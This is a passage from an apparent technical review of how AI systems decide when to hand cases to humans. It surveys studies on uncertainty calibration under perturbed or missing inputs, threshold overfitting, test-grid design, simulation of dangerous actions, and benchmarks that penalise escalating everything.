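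### Errors that rise without more uncertainty

Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, compared changes in accuracy with changes in uncertainty. They gave 12 vision-language models 1,680 multiple-choice questions about medical images and measured uncertainty in eight ways. They then replaced the correct option with "None of the options is correct", which became the right answer.

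Accuracy fell by 12.3 to 32.7 percentage points, but average uncertainty rarely rose to match. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 42.2% to 9.5%, yet its uncertainty based on the probability of the chosen answer fell by 1.9 points, and its ECE rose from 21.1% to 54.3%. Escalation blocks should detect this pattern, because with a fixed threshold on this measure, the hand-over rate would probably have changed little while errors increased sharply.

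The experiment kept the image and the question the same, so no input was missing. The change it tested was also artificial. The models rarely chose "None of the options is correct", so some of the errors may come from a bias against that kind of answer rather than a failure to interpret the image. But a system whose confidence doesn't drop in this situation is still unsafe to rely on.

The study also found that, among questions a model first answered correctly, those with higher original uncertainty were more likely to be answered incorrectly after the change. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the best uncertainty measure predicted these reversals with an AUC of 64.8%, which is better than chance but too weak to identify individual failures reliably.

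Fazla and colleagues also reported results for eight types of image, with 210 questions for each. Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered 69.3% of MRI questions correctly but only 32.3% of questions about tissue slides, where its ECE was about 40%. The standard error of each accuracy is about three points, so chance can't explain the 37-point gap.

### A frozen threshold that missed its target

Nandakishore's study shows why the hand-over threshold needs its own test. The model, Laya Typed-Decisions, answers questions about documents such as invoices and security alerts. The study aimed for at most 10% errors among accepted answers. It used 200 cases to calibrate the model's confidence and choose the threshold, then froze both and tested them on another 200.

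Among accepted answers, 9.2% were wrong on the calibration cases and 14.0% were wrong on the test cases, where the system accepted 67.2% of answers. The threshold was still useful, since accepting the same number of answers at random would have raised the error rate by about 6.5 percentage points.

A later analysis found that the main cause was using the same 1,000 calibration decisions to fit a flexible calibration method and to choose the threshold. The method had partly memorized those decisions and assigned low confidence to the incorrect ones, so the threshold looked safer than it was. Temperature scaling, which has only one adjustable number, would have given error rates of 9.4% on the calibration cases and 10.0% on the test cases.

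A stricter rule would also have helped. If Nandakishore had required the upper end of the confidence interval for the error rate to be below 10%, the error rate on the test cases would have been 10.1%, but the system would have accepted only 53.4% of the answers. *READY or Not* (2026) similarly sets the threshold for software agents by aiming five percentage points above the required reliability.

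Error rates also differed by type of document, which the average does not show. Among accepted answers, 26 of 177 were wrong for security alerts (14.7%) and 16 of 187 for invoices (8.6%). The overall figures imply that the other two types, customer service and records of software agents, together had 52 errors in 308 accepted answers (16.9%), a higher rate than for the security alerts, whose errors the paper emphasizes.

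Nandakishore also removed parts of the input. Without the message thread, accuracy on customer-service questions fell from 80.0% to 33.2%, while average confidence fell by 11.3 percentage points. Nandakishore describes lower confidence as the behaviour a hand-over system needs. Confidence did move in the right direction, but its drop was only about a quarter of the drop in accuracy.

In a small test on a new task, the model judged 120 claims about unfamiliar documents. With a confidence threshold of 0.65, it would have handed over 82.5% of them. But 5 of the 21 claims it accepted were wrong, so handing over most claims was not enough to keep the error rate among accepted claims below 10%.

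This is a single-author study of one small model. The answers counted as correct in its main experiments came from another language model, so the error rates measure disagreement with that model. The problem with the threshold doesn't depend on where those answers came from. It also occurred to a lesser extent when Nandakishore retrained the model, with errors rising from 8.7% to 10.3%.

### Missing inputs and calibration in one study

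In *PSM-WM*, Meng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a world model that predicts how a conversation will develop, such as which emotions will follow, from speech, sound and video. They measured F1 after removing increasing shares of the inputs at random, and after removing particular modalities. They tested calibration in a separate experiment, using ECE and two other measures of predicted probabilities.

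The PSM-WM paper reports that its model lost accuracy more slowly than other models and was better calibrated. But it doesn't report calibration for each missing modality, so the two experiments don't show whether the model's uncertainty estimates remain reliable when an input is missing. The model also doesn't predict the results of chosen actions, which the paper leaves to future work.

Nguyen and colleagues measured ECE for each combination of medical tests, which covers one axis of the grid, but their model does not include actions either.

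### Too many cells

A full grid of sensor combinations and action levels quickly becomes too large. With ten sensors and four action levels, it has 1,023 × 4 = 4,092 cells, and 500 cases in each would require about two million cases.

Hiding sensors in complete recordings saves as much work here as in calibration, since the same 500 pushes at each speed are enough to test every mask. Sharing the pushes makes the results for different masks correlated, but Bonferroni's correction is still valid. A smaller set of real sensor failures should show whether hiding a sensor has the same effect as losing it.

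It also makes sense to concentrate on likely failures. With ten sensors, only 56 masks have two or fewer sensors missing. If several sensors share a power supply, the tests should also include the loss of all of them.

Statistical models can share information between small cells, but they must assume how the cells are related. A common choice is to add one effect for the mask and another for the action. This would be a poor choice here because it assumes that the combination causes no additional problem, which is the assumption the crossed test is meant to check.

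### Arbitrary severity scales

The scales are partly arbitrary. Losing one important sensor can be worse than losing three minor ones, and the same percentage can mean different things in different datasets. In MuteBench, one dataset has 2 channels and another has 78. If each channel has a 50% chance of being removed and at least one must remain, at least a quarter of the cases in the first dataset lose nothing, while most cases in the second lose between 30 and 48 channels. Of those 78 channels, 64 are frequency bands from the same sound recording, so a real microphone failure would remove them together.

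Distance from the training data is also an imperfect scale. In Hansen and Wang's experiments, it was a weaker sign of failure than the model's own signals. A small change in an action may also change the outcome greatly, as when a slightly faster push tips a cup over.

The scale affects the order of the blocks and therefore which one fails first. It doesn't affect the measured coverage within a cell, as long as the developer defines the cells before seeing the results. Results are also easier to use in physical units, such as "coverage fails above 45 cm/s without lidar" rather than "coverage fails at severity 3".

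### Actions too dangerous to try

Some cells are too dangerous to test directly. A developer can't crash cars into people or give patients harmful doses to measure coverage.

Simulation is the usual alternative. *ECG-WM* (2026) presents a world model that simulates a patient's electrocardiogram after different drug treatments. For each treatment, it generates several possible electrocardiograms, and a separate diagnostic model estimates the risk in each. This can help doctors compare treatments without trying them, but it doesn't replace a calibration test, because all the simulated electrocardiograms may be wrong for an unfamiliar drug. The risk experiments used the five most common medications in the test data, so they don't show how the model handles unusual treatments.

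A test simulator should be independent of the model under test, and the developer should compare its results with real ones for milder actions. Robots can also push soft or light objects, and records of past accidents can supply some severe cases. Each substitute requires an assumption about how well it represents the real action.

If no acceptable test exists, the report should mark the cell as untested and the system should hand over any case that falls in it. Leaving the cell out of the table would make the system look better than the evidence supports.

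### Passing by handing over everything

A system can avoid errors by never making a decision. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of medical triage in Nigerian primary care, illustrates this with a rule that sends every patient for urgent treatment. The rule catches every urgent case (100% sensitivity) but correctly identifies none of the mild ones (0% specificity). The benchmark subtracts specificity from sensitivity to detect this kind of bias. A difference of zero doesn't prove that a system is useful, because a coin toss would also score about zero.

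It's better to set a maximum hand-over rate in advance, based on how many cases people can review. *Authority-Preserving Evaluation of Medical Vision-Language Assistants* (2026) limits escalation to the capacity of a simulated skin clinic and penalizes escalating too much or too little. The two basic penalties are equal for a general clinic, but for a specialist clinic focused on safety, the penalty for escalating too little is twice as large.

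In the invented grid, the robot hands 25% of the fastest pushes to staff when it has lidar and touch but no camera. If staff can review only 15%, this cell fails even though its coverage is 90%.

A very high hand-over rate also makes the error rate hard to measure. In one of Nandakishore's experiments, the system accepted a document only if it was confident about all five answers, and it accepted 11 of 200. Even if every answer in those 11 had been right, the 95% upper limit on the share of accepted documents with an error would have been about 24%.
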